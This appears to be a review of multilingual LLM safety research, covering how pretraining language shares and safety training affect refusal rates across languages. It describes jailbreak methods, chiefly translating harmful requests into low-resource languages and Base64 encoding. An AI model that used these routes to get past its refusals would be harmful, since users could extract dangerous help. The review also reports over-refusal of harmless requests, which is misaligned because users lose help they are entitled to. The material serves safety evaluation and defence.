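# Language shares in pretraining data and refusal of harmful requests across languages

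## Background: multilingual training and how refusal is measured

Large language models learn to predict text and can then answer questions and follow instructions. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as for help making a bomb, but a model that refuses a harmful request in English will often answer the same request in a language with little digital text, such as Zulu or Hmong. The cause is hard to establish because these languages usually lack both text from which a model could learn the language and examples of refusals written in it.

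### Pretraining and language share

Developers build a model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The pretraining mixture is the set of data sources and languages in that text, with the proportion of each.

Few developers publish the language shares of their pretraining data. Meta did for Llama 2, and *MEXA* (2024) reproduces the figures, which include 89.70% English, 0.17% German, 0.07% Ukrainian and 0.04% Catalan. Outsiders have to estimate the shares for most other models. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) does this for several downloadable models by having them generate random text and counting the languages that appear. The method assumes that a model's output has the same language shares as its training data, and Llama 2 is one of the few models for which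 anyone can check this.

A language's share is the fraction of pretraining tokens in that language, and its token count is the number of those tokens. If a mixture of 100 billion tokens includes 1 billion in Swahili, the Swahili share is 1%. If the developer adds another 100 billion tokens of English, the Swahili share falls to 0.5%, but the model is still trained on the same 1 billion Swahili tokens. If the developer instead doubles the data in every language, the Swahili share stays at 1% and the count rises to 2 billion.

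Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, designed their experiments around this difference. In one series, they held the total at 100 billion tokens, so a mixture with 60% English left 40 billion tokens for all other languages together. In the other, they held the non-English text at 90 billion tokens and added English, so a mixture with 60% English had 225 billion tokens in total. At 60% English, the second series therefore had more than twice as much non-English text as the first.

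Developers rarely take languages in the proportions in which they find them, because English would then crowd out nearly everything else. The usual correction is temperature sampling. If p(L) is the natural share of language L in the available text, the developer draws from it with probability

q(L) = p(L)^(1/τ) ÷ [sum of p(K)^(1/τ) over all languages K]

where τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 the natural shares stay as they are, and as τ grows the distribution approaches equal shares for all. With just two languages at 99% and 1%, a temperature of 1.21 lifts the smaller one to about 2.2%, and a temperature of 3.3, the value that Foroutan and colleagues used, lifts it to about 20%. In a real corpus of eleven languages, *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) reports that English made up 94.3% of the words and, after sampling at τ = 1.21, 89.7% of the training sentences. The team chose that temperature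 to match Llama 2.

On a fixed budget, giving more tokens to a rare language leaves fewer for the others. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports that raising the temperature from 1.43 to 3.33 for a small multilingual model improved prediction in its low-resource language but worsened it in several of the large ones, and the developers decided against the change. A rare language may also run out of text, so that the model sees the same documents repeatedly and starts to memorise them. To limit this repetition, *UniMax* (2023) proposes spreading the budget as evenly as possible while capping the number of passes through each language's text. A language's share, token count and amount of distinct text are therefore three separate quantities, and a change in the sampling rule can affect all of them for many languages at once.

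The label "low-resource" is less precise than any of these quantities. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages: high-resource above 1%, medium between 0.1% and 1%, and low below 0.1%. Other researchers use different lists. Deng and colleagues class Arabic as medium and Bengali as low, but *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) classes Arabic as high and Bengali as medium. A language's share of the web is also a poor guide to its share of a particular model's training data. German is high-resource on every usual list but made up less than 0.2% of Llama 2's pretraining data.

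### Safety training

After pretraining, a language model mostly continues whatever text it receives. Safety training later teaches it to refuse harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model harmful requests paired with good refusals and train it to reproduce the refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

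Both methods need examples, and safety coverage means which languages those examples are in and how many there are in each. English is the dominant language. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that even large languages other than English received very little attention. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) gives some practical reasons. Native speakers who will write harmful requests are expensive and slow to recruit, and the language models that could translate such requests in bulk tend to refuse.

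Developers of commercial models mostly do not disclose which languages their safety data covers. Meta published the languages in Llama 2's pretraining data but, as *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) points out, not those in its safety data. Developers whose safety data is mostly English depend on cross-lingual transfer, in which refusals learned in English carry over to other languages.

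### How a refusal test works

Researchers start with a list of harmful requests in English. Yong, Menghini and Bach used the 520 requests in AdvBench, while Deng and colleagues assembled 315 of their own and named the multilingual version MultiJail. Researchers translate each request into every language under study and give the translations to the model, usually with random variation in its output turned off. They then translate the responses back into English and grade them.

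Translation errors can make a refusal test invalid. A garbled request may no longer be harmful, and an ambiguous word may lead to a response on a different topic. In the AdvBench test, GPT-4 sometimes responded to a request for a hacking script as if "script" meant a theatre script. Yong, Menghini and Bach relied on Google Translate. Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate MultiJail and a separate group check a sample, aiming for a pass rate above 97%. They used machine translation for the responses, reasoning that a polished translation isn't needed to tell whether a response is safe.

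Graders then sort each response into three classes. A refusal declines to help. A harmful answer addresses the request as asked. An irrelevant response does neither: the model repeats a phrase, produces nonsense, or only identifies the language and translates the request into English.

Yong, Menghini and Bach graded responses by hand, but most later studies use another language model as the grader, and its reliability varies by language. Deng and colleagues compared GPT-4's grades with human ones and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) checked their grader against native speakers of five Indian languages. Kappa was 0.91 in Hindi but only 0.56 in Telugu, where four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*,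 a joint project of government AI safety institutes, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found that model and human grades differed on 15.0% of responses in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese, which is not a low-resource language. The most common disagreement was over responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content anyway, which the grading model did not flag. Differences of a few points between two languages can therefore come from the grader alone.

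### The rates and their denominators

The most common summary is the harmful-answer rate, which papers call attack success rate or jailbreak success rate: the number of harmful answers divided by the number of all requests. Shen and colleagues replaced it with two figures:

harmful rate = harmful ÷ (harmful + harmless)

following rate = 1 − (irrelevant ÷ all)

"Harmless" here means that the model recognised the request as malicious and refused. The harmful rate thus excludes irrelevant responses from its denominator, and the following rate is the share of responses that were relevant. Multiplying the two gives the share of all requests that received a harmful answer.

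The table applies these definitions to the grades that Yong and colleagues gave GPT-4's responses in 2023. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns are calculated from the first three.

| Language | Harmful answer (of all requests) | Refusal | Irrelevant | Harmful rate (of relevant responses) | Following rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 | 75.6 | 70.2 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 | 48.8 | 88.3 |
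| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 | 86.2 | 33.5 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 | 46.6 | 34.2 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 | 14.1 | 94.0 |
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 100.0 |

Hmong looks much safer than Zulu when all requests are counted, but it is the worst language in the table when only relevant responses are counted, because GPT-4 refused only about 24 of the 520 Hmong requests and gave irrelevant responses to about 346. Scots Gaelic and Guarani differ by 27 percentage points across all requests but by only two across relevant responses, so nearly all of the difference comes from how often GPT-4 gave a relevant response.

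The rate over all requests is the one needed to estimate how much harmful material a user could extract. The rate over relevant responses is closer to a measure of the model's readiness to refuse once it has understood a request. It is an imperfect measure because the requests a model understands in a language it handles poorly may well be the shorter and plainer ones. The Hmong figure of 86% is also based on 174 responses.

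Other studies treat irrelevant responses differently. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, had a model grade responses from 5 (safe refusal) to 1 (unsafe), with 0 for invalid responses, and treated the zeros as missing data. Only 0.7% of their responses were invalid or missing, so this choice had little effect. Vij and colleagues counted a response as acceptable only if it was both safe and relevant, so irrelevant responses failed. During the exercise, they added a "not applicable" label for cases that fitted none of the existing labels.

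A grader who checks only whether the model helped can also mistake a garbled response for a refusal. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) call such failures to help incidental non-assistance. They found it often in ten African languages and warn that a refusal score that ignores language quality can make a model look safer than it is. How much this matters depends on the model. On their 100-point scale for linguistic quality, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 8.4 in the African languages and 74.1 in English, while OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.6 Luna scored 86.2 and 99.0.

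A model can also have a low harmful-answer rate because it refuses too much. Researchers measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Neuwinger and colleagues make such pairs from templates. They remove the harmful words from a request, translate the remaining template, and fill the gap once with harmful words and once with harmless ones. In one test set, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to 0.4% of the translated harmful requests but refused 31.8% of their harmless counterparts. The true over-refusal rate is probably lower, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Even so, refusing so many harmless versions means the model is reacting partly to the template and not only to the harm in the request.

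### Two explanations of the gap

One explanation for the gap is that the model learned the low-resource language in pretraining, but its safety training contained few or no refusals in that language, and the refusals it learned in English did not carry over. Deng and colleagues give this explanation, as do Yong, Menghini and Bach.

The other explanation is that the model has seen little text in the language and so understands it too poorly to recognise a request as harmful, or to learn much from refusals written in it. Shen and colleagues found that safety training in low-resource languages brought little improvement, and they concluded that the gap originates in pretraining.

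Uneven pretraining and scarce native-language safety data can both affect the same model. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, lists both among the causes of weaker safety in low-resource languages. The usual test compares one safety-trained model across several languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) argues that this comparison cannot separate a weakness the model already had in a language from an effect of the safety training.

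## Why one change in the data moves competence and refusal together

Developers add text in a language so that the model understands and writes it better, but this can also affect the harmful-answer rate in at least five ways. The model understands more requests in that language, and it may more readily apply refusals learned in English to them. Its harmful answers become more usable. The added text may influence how the model responds to harmful requests, and if the total token count stays the same, the model trains on less English. Some of these effects raise the harmful-answer rate and others lower it, and a refusal test measures only the net result.

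### How language share can affect refusal

A model has to understand a request before it can answer it or recognise it as harmful. Better comprehension therefore turns some irrelevant responses into refusals and others into harmful answers, in proportions that depend on the safety training. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model learns to follow instructions in some forms without learning to refuse harmful requests in them. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) call this mismatched generalisation in *Jailbroken*.

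Their main example is Base64, a standard code that rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. They encoded 32 harmful requests and gave them to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them, and 91% of its responses were unclear, 6% were refusals and 3% were harmful answers. GPT-4 understood the code, and none of its responses were unclear, 66% were refusals and 34% were harmful answers. The stronger model gave both more refusals and more harmful answers. Wei and colleagues conclude that making models larger won't solve the problem, because abilities can grow faster than safety training extends to them. By the same reasoning, adding Zulu text to the pretraining data could make a model more dangerous in Zulu if its safety training stays in English.

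*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested ten newer models with harmful requests in English, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Each request included the address of an English web page that helped with the harmful task, and the model could fetch the page. Among answers written after fetching it, the harmful share in four commercial models was 46.5% for English requests and 60.7% for requests in the other languages. In four small open models, it fell from 64.3% for English to 52.7% for the others. The small models understood much less, and could state the goal of 99.2% of the English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the other four languages. More pretraining text in Igbo might therefore make the small models behave more like the commercial ones, with more harmful answers.

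More text in a language may also help refusals carry over from English. If a model represents a Spanish sentence and its English translation in nearly the same way, training that changes its response to one should also change its response to the other. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) tested this with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. All the pairs were in English. In mGPT, a small multilingual model, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46.8% to 3.9% on average across 17 languages. Toxicity tended to fall more in languages whose sentences the model could better match to their English translations, with a correlation of 0.73. It fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the fewest pretraining tokens.

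This fits the idea that a larger share improves transfer, but the languages that improved most were Germanic and Romance, which are also the closest to English. Li and colleagues also contrast their result with earlier ones on refusal, pointing out that avoiding toxic language when continuing a text transfers more easily than refusing a request. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that safety behaviour learned from high-resource languages did not reliably transfer to other languages unless the training included some data in those languages.

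A model that understands a request and is willing to help may still write the language too badly to produce anything useful. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the 43% harmful-answer rate that Yong and colleagues had found for GPT-4 in Scots Gaelic. They found that the responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their own grading method gives a refusal zero and scores every other response by how specific and convincing it is:

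score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

If a language's share increased, such a grader would record more harm because the model's answers had improved, even if the model were no more willing to help. A grader who checks only whether the response is on topic would miss most of that change. To measure ability separately from willingness, Souly and colleagues used Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained it to undo its safety training. They rewrote harmful requests using 37 jailbreaks, or ways of getting past a model's refusals. The jailbreaks that worked best on safety-trained models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse.

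A model can also appear safer in a language because it writes that language poorly. In the small models that Nawal and colleagues tested, unusable answers rose from 8.2% of responses in English to 22.0% in the four lower-resource languages. The share of harmful responses fell, while refusals stayed near 25%. These estimates come from an automated grader that no human checked.

The content of the added text matters as well as its language. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared copies of a model that had received either ordinary web text or safety-related text at the end of pretraining. Both then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. On all three benchmarks, preference training reduced refusal less in the copy that had received safety-related text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained models from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. More text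 that portrayed AI positively improved the models' alignment scores, and the improvement lasted through later training. Those scores measure how an AI system itself behaves, not whether it refuses a user's request.

Whether the content of a new language will raise or lower refusal is hard to predict. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that adding toxic text from the forum 4chan to a clean web corpus made models easier to detoxify afterwards, up to a threshold. Developers also cannot easily control the content of rare-language text. *Apertus* (2025), on an open multilingual model, describes toxicity classifiers for nine languages, but *MADLAD-400* (2023), on a web dataset in 419 languages, reports that reliable classifiers do not exist for all of them. It also reports that text in the rarest languages is disproportionately religious.

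Some of the added text may not be in the right language. *Quality at a Glance* (2021) audited samples of 100 sentences from mC4, a large multilingual web corpus. In the Shona sample, 58% of the sentences were in another language, and in the Igbo sample, 44% were not language at all. A developer who doubled the nominal Shona share with such data would add much less Shona than the nominal share indicates.

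Finally, when the total number of tokens is fixed, giving one language a larger share can leave less English text and so weaken the model's English, the language of most safety examples. In Foroutan and colleagues' fixed-total series, Bengali had 0.2 billion tokens when the mixture was 90% English and 2.0 billion when it contained no English.

Reducing the amount of English data may also weaken transfer. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) used clones of English, which have the same text but separate vocabularies. Models trained on equal amounts of two clones generalised little from one to the other, but they generalised better when the amounts were unequal. The pattern was less clear between English and French. Adding a language can also worsen prediction in the others because the model's capacity is limited, which *ATLAS* (2025) calls the curse of multilinguality.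 A model can therefore get worse at English even if the number of English tokens stays the same.

### Two models with the same harmful-answer rate

A simple calculation shows how an increase in comprehension can hide an improvement in refusal. Suppose that a model understands a request with probability c and refuses an understood request with probability r. It gives a harmful answer to any request that it understands and does not refuse, and irrelevant text to any request that it does not understand. Then

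harmful answers = c × (1 − r)

refusals = c × r

irrelevant responses = 1 − c

Suppose that a developer raises a language's share, and that c rises from 0.5 to 1.0 and r from 0.6 to 0.8.

| | c | r | Harmful answers | Refusals | Irrelevant | Following rate | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| After | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

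The harmful-answer rate over all requests is 0.20 both before and after the change, because the model understands twice as many requests but is half as likely to answer one that it understands. The overall rate therefore does not show either change. When comprehension doubles, the rate falls only if the chance of answering an understood request falls by more than half.

The two rates that Shen and colleagues use do separate the cases, because under these assumptions the following rate equals c and the harmful rate equals 1 − r.

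*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) reports a result close to this example. Native speakers graded six models' responses to harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful answers to 31% of requests in both Yoruba and Pidgin. It refused none of the Yoruba requests but 36% of the Pidgin ones, and the graders judged that it had understood 31% of the Yoruba requests and 68% of the Pidgin ones. If responses that were neither harmful answers nor refusals count as irrelevant, the harmful rate as Shen and colleagues define it is 100% in Yoruba and 46% in Pidgin.

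The comparison depends heavily on the denominator. Anyanwu and colleagues also report harmful answers as a share of all responses that were not refusals, including irrelevant ones. On that measure Yoruba scores 31% and Pidgin 48%, so Pidgin now looks worse.

The comprehension grades are uncertain. For GPT-4o mini in English, 65% of responses were harmful answers or refusals, but graders marked only 50% of all responses as showing comprehension, so they must have marked some of these as not understood. The graded sample also works out to only about 120 responses per model and language, so differences of a few points mean little.

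### Answering without seeing the harm

The calculation above assumes that a model either understands a request or doesn't. In practice, a model may understand a request well enough to answer it but not well enough to see why the answer would be dangerous. For example, a question about mixing two cleaning products may contain no violent words. *All Languages Matter* (2023) reports that the hardest category in its multilingual safety test consisted of texts like this, which require common sense to see that physical harm would follow.

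To include such cases, let a be the probability that a model understands a request well enough to respond to it, s the probability that it then recognises the harm, and w the probability that it refuses once it has recognised the harm. If it answers whenever it does not refuse, then

following rate = a

harmful rate = 1 − s × w

Suppose two models can respond to every request, so that a = 1. One recognises the harm in half of the harmful requests and refuses 80% of those. The other always recognises the harm but refuses only 40% of the time. Both have a following rate of 100% and a harmful rate of 60%, so the rates that Shen and colleagues use don't distinguish the first model, which needs a better command of the language, from the second, which needs more safety training.

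Researchers can try to measure s by asking the model what a request is for. Nawal and colleagues did this in a separate test and compared the answers with the models' behaviour, leaving out requests about copyright. When the small models understood a request in a lower-resource language, the share of harmful responses was about the same as for those requests in English (71.0% against 67.9%). When they did not understand it, the share was lower than in English (53.7% against 63.8%).

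Even so, the small models gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests whose purpose they could not state. The English web page probably supplied much of the harmful content. A model that misunderstands a request can therefore still give a harmful answer, rather than irrelevant text, if it has other material to draw on.

Other evidence suggests that models can recognise harm and still fail to act on it. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) found that comprehension did not reliably lead to safe behaviour in five models given derogatory speech in Bangla, although the basic test had only 53 items. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that a model's internal activations can be used to distinguish harmful from harmless requests even in languages in which it seldom refuses. Both results point to a low w, but they do not rule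 out a low s for other models or for requests whose harm is less obvious.

### Why the effects may not add up

Even with a perfect measure of refusal, the gap might not divide neatly into a part due to pretraining and a part due to safety training. Consider an invented language in which a developer can raise the pretraining share, add safety examples, or do both. The harmful-answer rates, in percent, are:

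| | No added safety examples | Added safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original share | 60 | 45 |
| Larger share | 50 | 10 |

If the developer raises the share first, the rate falls by 10 points, from 60 to 50. If the developer adds the safety examples first, the same increase in share lowers the rate by 35 points, from 45 to 10. The safety examples lower the rate by 15 points if they come first and by 40 if they come second.

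The two changes add 10 and 15 points separately but 50 together, which is 25 more than their sum. This could be because a model learns little from refusals in a language it processes poorly, while a model that processes the language well but was not trained on refusals in it often gives harmful answers.

Averaging over the two orders credits 22.5 points to share and 27.5 to safety examples. These numbers add up to 50, but neither is the effect of making one change alone. Ratios have the same problem, because the larger share cuts the rate by a sixth without the safety examples and by almost four-fifths with them.

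A comparison of languages in a released model usually provides only two of the four cells. English has a large share of the pretraining data and many safety examples, while Zulu has little of either. Such a comparison would show the 50-point gap between 60 and 10, but without the two middle cells it could not separate the effect of pretraining share from that of safety examples.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

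To fill the missing cells, researchers would have to vary language share and safety coverage independently. One way is to take a language with plenty of text, such as German, and choose how much of it to include in the pretraining data. Researchers can also easily find native German speakers to check the results.

They would need at least three pretraining mixtures:

- 10 billion German tokens and 90 billion English tokens (10/90)
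- 40 billion German tokens and 60 billion English tokens (40/60)
- 40 billion German tokens and 360 billion English tokens (40/360)

The 10/90 and 40/60 mixtures have the same total, so the extra German replaces English, as in the fixed-total budget. The 40/60 and 40/360 mixtures have the same amount of German and differ only in English, as in the fixed-multilingual budget. German makes up 10% of both the 10/90 and 40/360 mixtures, but the 40/360 mixture has four times as many German tokens. Comparing all three can therefore show whether the German share, the number of German tokens or the amount of English matters most.

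Two copies of each pretrained model would then receive different versions of the same safety training, giving six models. One version would be entirely in English, and the second would have half of its examples translated into German. Both would use the same requests and the same number of examples, so any difference between the two copies would come from the language of the safety training.

The researchers would test each model in German and English on harmful requests and on harmless requests that resemble them. They would also measure German competence on harmless tasks. They would use simple instructions to test basic comprehension, and ask for detailed directions to test whether the model could produce a usable answer. They would ask the model to label the purpose of requests to estimate how often it recognises harm. Results in English would show what the model lost when German text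 replaced English text.

The table gives the harmful rate in German that each explanation predicts when taken alone.

| Pretraining mixture (German/English) | Language of safety examples | Missing safety examples | Weak command of German | Both are needed | Too little English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10/90 | English | High | High | High | Medium |
| 40/60 | English | High | Low | High | High |
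| 40/360 | English | High | Low | High | Low |
| 10/90 | English and German | Low | High | High | Low |
| 40/60 | English and German | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| 40/360 | English and German | Low | Low | Low | Low |

If missing safety examples are the only cause, German safety examples lower the harmful rate in every mixture, and the amount of German text makes no difference. If weak command of German is the only cause, the 10/90 models stay unsafe even with German safety examples, and the 40/60 and 40/360 models refuse well even without them. If a model needs both safety examples and a good command of German, only the models with 40 billion German tokens and German safety examples have a low harmful rate. The last column assumes that the refusals come from English and carry over less well when the model has seen less English.

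The table is based on the assumption that command of German depends on the number of German tokens. If it depends on their share of the data instead, the 40/360 models should do no better than the 10/90 models on harmless German tasks, and the predictions for weak command would change.

The harmful-answer rate over all requests would show whether mismatched generalisation is occurring. Suppose that safety training is only in English, that refusals do not carry over to German, and that the 10/90 model understands little German. Its harmful-answer rate would then be low because most of its responses would be irrelevant. The 40/60 model would understand more requests and give more harmful answers, even if the harmful rate among relevant responses stayed the same. If the overall rate rose in this way and scores on harmless tasks also improved, the added text would have improved the model's German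 but not its refusal.

Comparing these six models would not show whether the content of the German text mattered. To test that, the researchers could use German translations of the English documents they remove, or clones of English, which keep the content identical. A clone is otherwise a poor substitute for a real language, because it has exactly the same grammar as English. They would also have to repeat the experiment with languages less closely related to English than German is, and with several random starting points, because two training runs on the same data can give different refusal rates.

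## Tests of released models with translated harmful requests

Most evidence on the refusal gap comes from researchers who translate harmful requests and give them to released models. These tests don't require access to a model's training, so researchers have run them on many models and languages. In most tests, models gave more harmful answers in at least some low-resource languages than in English. But the gap varies widely between models, and researchers usually have to guess what was in the training data.

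### The first tests in 2023

Yong and colleagues tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 in English and twelve other languages, four each from the low-, medium- and high-resource groups. In English, it gave harmful answers to just under 1% of requests. For 79% of requests, it gave a harmful answer in at least one of the four low-resource languages (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani). The same measure was 22% for the medium-resource languages and 11% for the high-resource ones.

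The 79% is the success rate for an attacker who tries all four languages. The highest rate for a single language was 53%, in Zulu, and the average was 35%. If success in one language were independent of success in the others, the four rates would combine to 84%, so much of the 79% comes from having four attempts.

Yong and colleagues attribute the gap to unequal safety training data, but they say their tests show how translation gets past GPT-4's safeguards without showing why. OpenAI had not disclosed how GPT-4 learned these languages. Yong and colleagues also did not examine whether the many irrelevant responses in Hmong and Guarani came from bad translations or from GPT-4's weak command of the languages.

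Deng and colleagues linked the gap more directly to the amount of text in each language. In a pilot with 15 requests in 30 languages, ChatGPT's harmful-answer rate rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones. They then tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 with MultiJail in English and nine other languages. ChatGPT's average rate was 4.3% in high-resource languages, 11.3% in medium-resource languages and 14.9% in low-resource languages. GPT-4's averages were 3.6%, 4.1% and 10.2%. Both models' rates were below 1% in English.

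Individual languages fit this pattern less well. ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 7.9% of requests in Swahili but to 18.1% in Thai, which has a larger share of the web. The low-resource group's average is high because of Bengali, at 28.3%. Without Bengali, the average falls to 8.3%, below the medium group's. Removing Bengali does not have this effect on GPT-4's results.

The third early study, *All Languages Matter*, introduced XSafety, a set of 2,800 test items in each of ten widely spoken languages. Across four models, an average of 8.0% of responses were unsafe in English and 22.9% in the other languages, with the highest rates in Bengali (47.0%) and Hindi (33.8%). The study concludes that the languages with the most unsafe responses are generally those with the least pretraining data. Its analysis of ChatGPT uses the language shares of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, because OpenAI had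 not published ChatGPT's.

These shares predict ChatGPT's results only loosely. Hindi and Bengali each made up 0.01% or less of GPT-3's data and had high unsafe rates, at 18.3% and 37.4%. But French and German, with 1.82% and 1.47% of the data, had higher unsafe rates than Chinese and Arabic, with 0.10% and 0.03%. The rates were 13.7% for French and 14.7% for German, compared with 8.1% for Chinese and 9.2% for Arabic. Across the eight non-English languages with a usable figure, the rank correlation between a smaller share and a higher unsafe rate is only about 0.3, and it becomes negative when Hindi and Bengali are excluded.

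Grading errors may account for some of the exceptions. In a sample that people also graded, the automated grader marked 10.0% of ChatGPT's French responses and 8.0% of its Spanish responses as unsafe. The human graders marked 6.6% of the French responses and 9.5% of the Spanish ones, which reverses the order of the two languages.

### Models with different training

Deng and colleagues also ran MultiJail on three models whose weights anyone can download. Llama 2 Chat had received extensive safety training. Vicuna had been trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT and GPT-4 and had no specific safety training. SeaLLM had been pretrained and fine-tuned in Southeast Asian languages, including Thai.

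The table gives the results in percent. The last column is calculated from the others, and its denominator includes harmless answers as well as refusals.

| Model | Language | Harmful answer (of all requests) | Irrelevant | Harmful answer (of relevant responses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | English | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Bengali | 1.3 | 40.6 | 2.1 |
| Vicuna | English | 57.1 | 5.1 | 60.2 |
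| Vicuna | Bengali | 23.5 | 74.6 | 92.5 |
| SeaLLM | English | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| SeaLLM | Thai | 4.4 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| SeaLLM | Bengali | 26.0 | 59.4 | 64.1 |
| SeaLLM | Swahili | 30.5 | 64.1 | 84.9 |

Llama 2 Chat often failed to give a relevant response in Bengali, but it rarely gave a harmful one. A weak command of a language therefore does not always lead to harmful answers. Vicuna looks safer in Bengali than in English when safety is measured across all requests, but much less safe when it is measured only across relevant responses.

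XSafety found the opposite ranking for Vicuna even when all responses are counted, with 6.0% unsafe in English and 81.6% in Bengali. The two tests used different requests and probably different versions of the model. MultiJail's grader also had a separate class for irrelevant responses, while XSafety's could only label responses safe or unsafe. If those irrelevant responses counted as unsafe, Vicuna's unsafe rate in Bengali in MultiJail would be 98%.

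SeaLLM was far safer in Thai than in Bengali or Swahili. Deng and colleagues attribute this to safety tuning in specific languages, but SeaLLM's developers had also pretrained it on more Thai text, and either change could explain the difference.

### Changes since 2023

Some newer models show almost no gap between languages on direct requests. Anyanwu and colleagues report a safety gap of −0.07 in Yoruba and −0.01 in Nigerian Pidgin for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, where zero means no difference from English and a positive number means the model is more vulnerable than in English. Neuwinger and colleagues tested Qwen and GPT-OSS models that gave harmful answers in under 1% of scored responses in each of Amharic, Bengali and English. *PowerBench* (2026) cites a study by Marx and Dunaiski in which language significantly affected harmful output in multi-turn conversations but not in single requests.

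Other models still have a gap between languages. *RefusEU* (2026) describes a study by Kanepajs and colleagues that tested GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 in the European Union's 24 official languages. Jailbreaks tended to succeed more often in the lower-resource languages with both models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports a joint test of two models. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili (Swahili), at least one model gave acceptable responses to only about half of the jailbreak attempts. Japanese and Korean have far more digital text than Kiswahili, so scarce text alone cannot explain those results.

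A small or negative gap can also mean that a model does not understand the requests. Aya 101, an open multilingual model, had a gap of −0.35 in Yoruba, which Anyanwu and colleagues attribute to its understanding only 28% of the requests. Nawal and colleagues used an automated grader to sort the non-harmful answers of four small models. In Igbo and Swahili, 17.9% of these answers were refusals, and another 79.2% either declined because of the language or provided nothing usable. In Chinese and Hindi, 40.0% were refusals and 51.5% fell into the second group.

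The gap also depends on how the user asks. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize*, tested six models in ten languages. In high-resource languages, the models were safer with plain requests but more vulnerable to adversarial ones, which disguise the request or pressure the model to comply. Deng and colleagues found a similar change in 2023. When they added a well-known English jailbreak to the translated requests, ChatGPT's harmful-answer rate was about 80% at every resource level. When they translated the jailbreak as well, the average rate fell from 81% to 59%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages.

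One explanation is that a jailbreak only works if the model can follow a long set of instructions. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that two small open models refused adversarial requests more often in several languages than in English. In Bengali, the increase was 27.8 points for one model and 41.1 for the other. When the models did not refuse, their answers outside English scored 51 and 55 out of 100 for harmfulness, against 73 in English. The study attributes this to the models being worse at following role-play in those languages. A limit on response length also cut off more of the non-English answers, because other scripts need more tokens for the same content. More pretraining text in Bengali could therefore make these models easier to jailbreak in Bengali.

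### Ten models in 79 languages

The broadest test so far covers ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, counted only requests that a model had answered safely in English:

bypass rate = (safe in English and unsafe in translation) ÷ safe in English

The models' average bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. This measure excludes requests that a model would answer harmfully in any language. A simple difference in unsafe rates between languages can be misleading for models that answer many such requests. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), a company account of what appears to be an earlier version of the same study, describes some models whose unsafe rate rose by less than 6 points outside English because it was already high in English.

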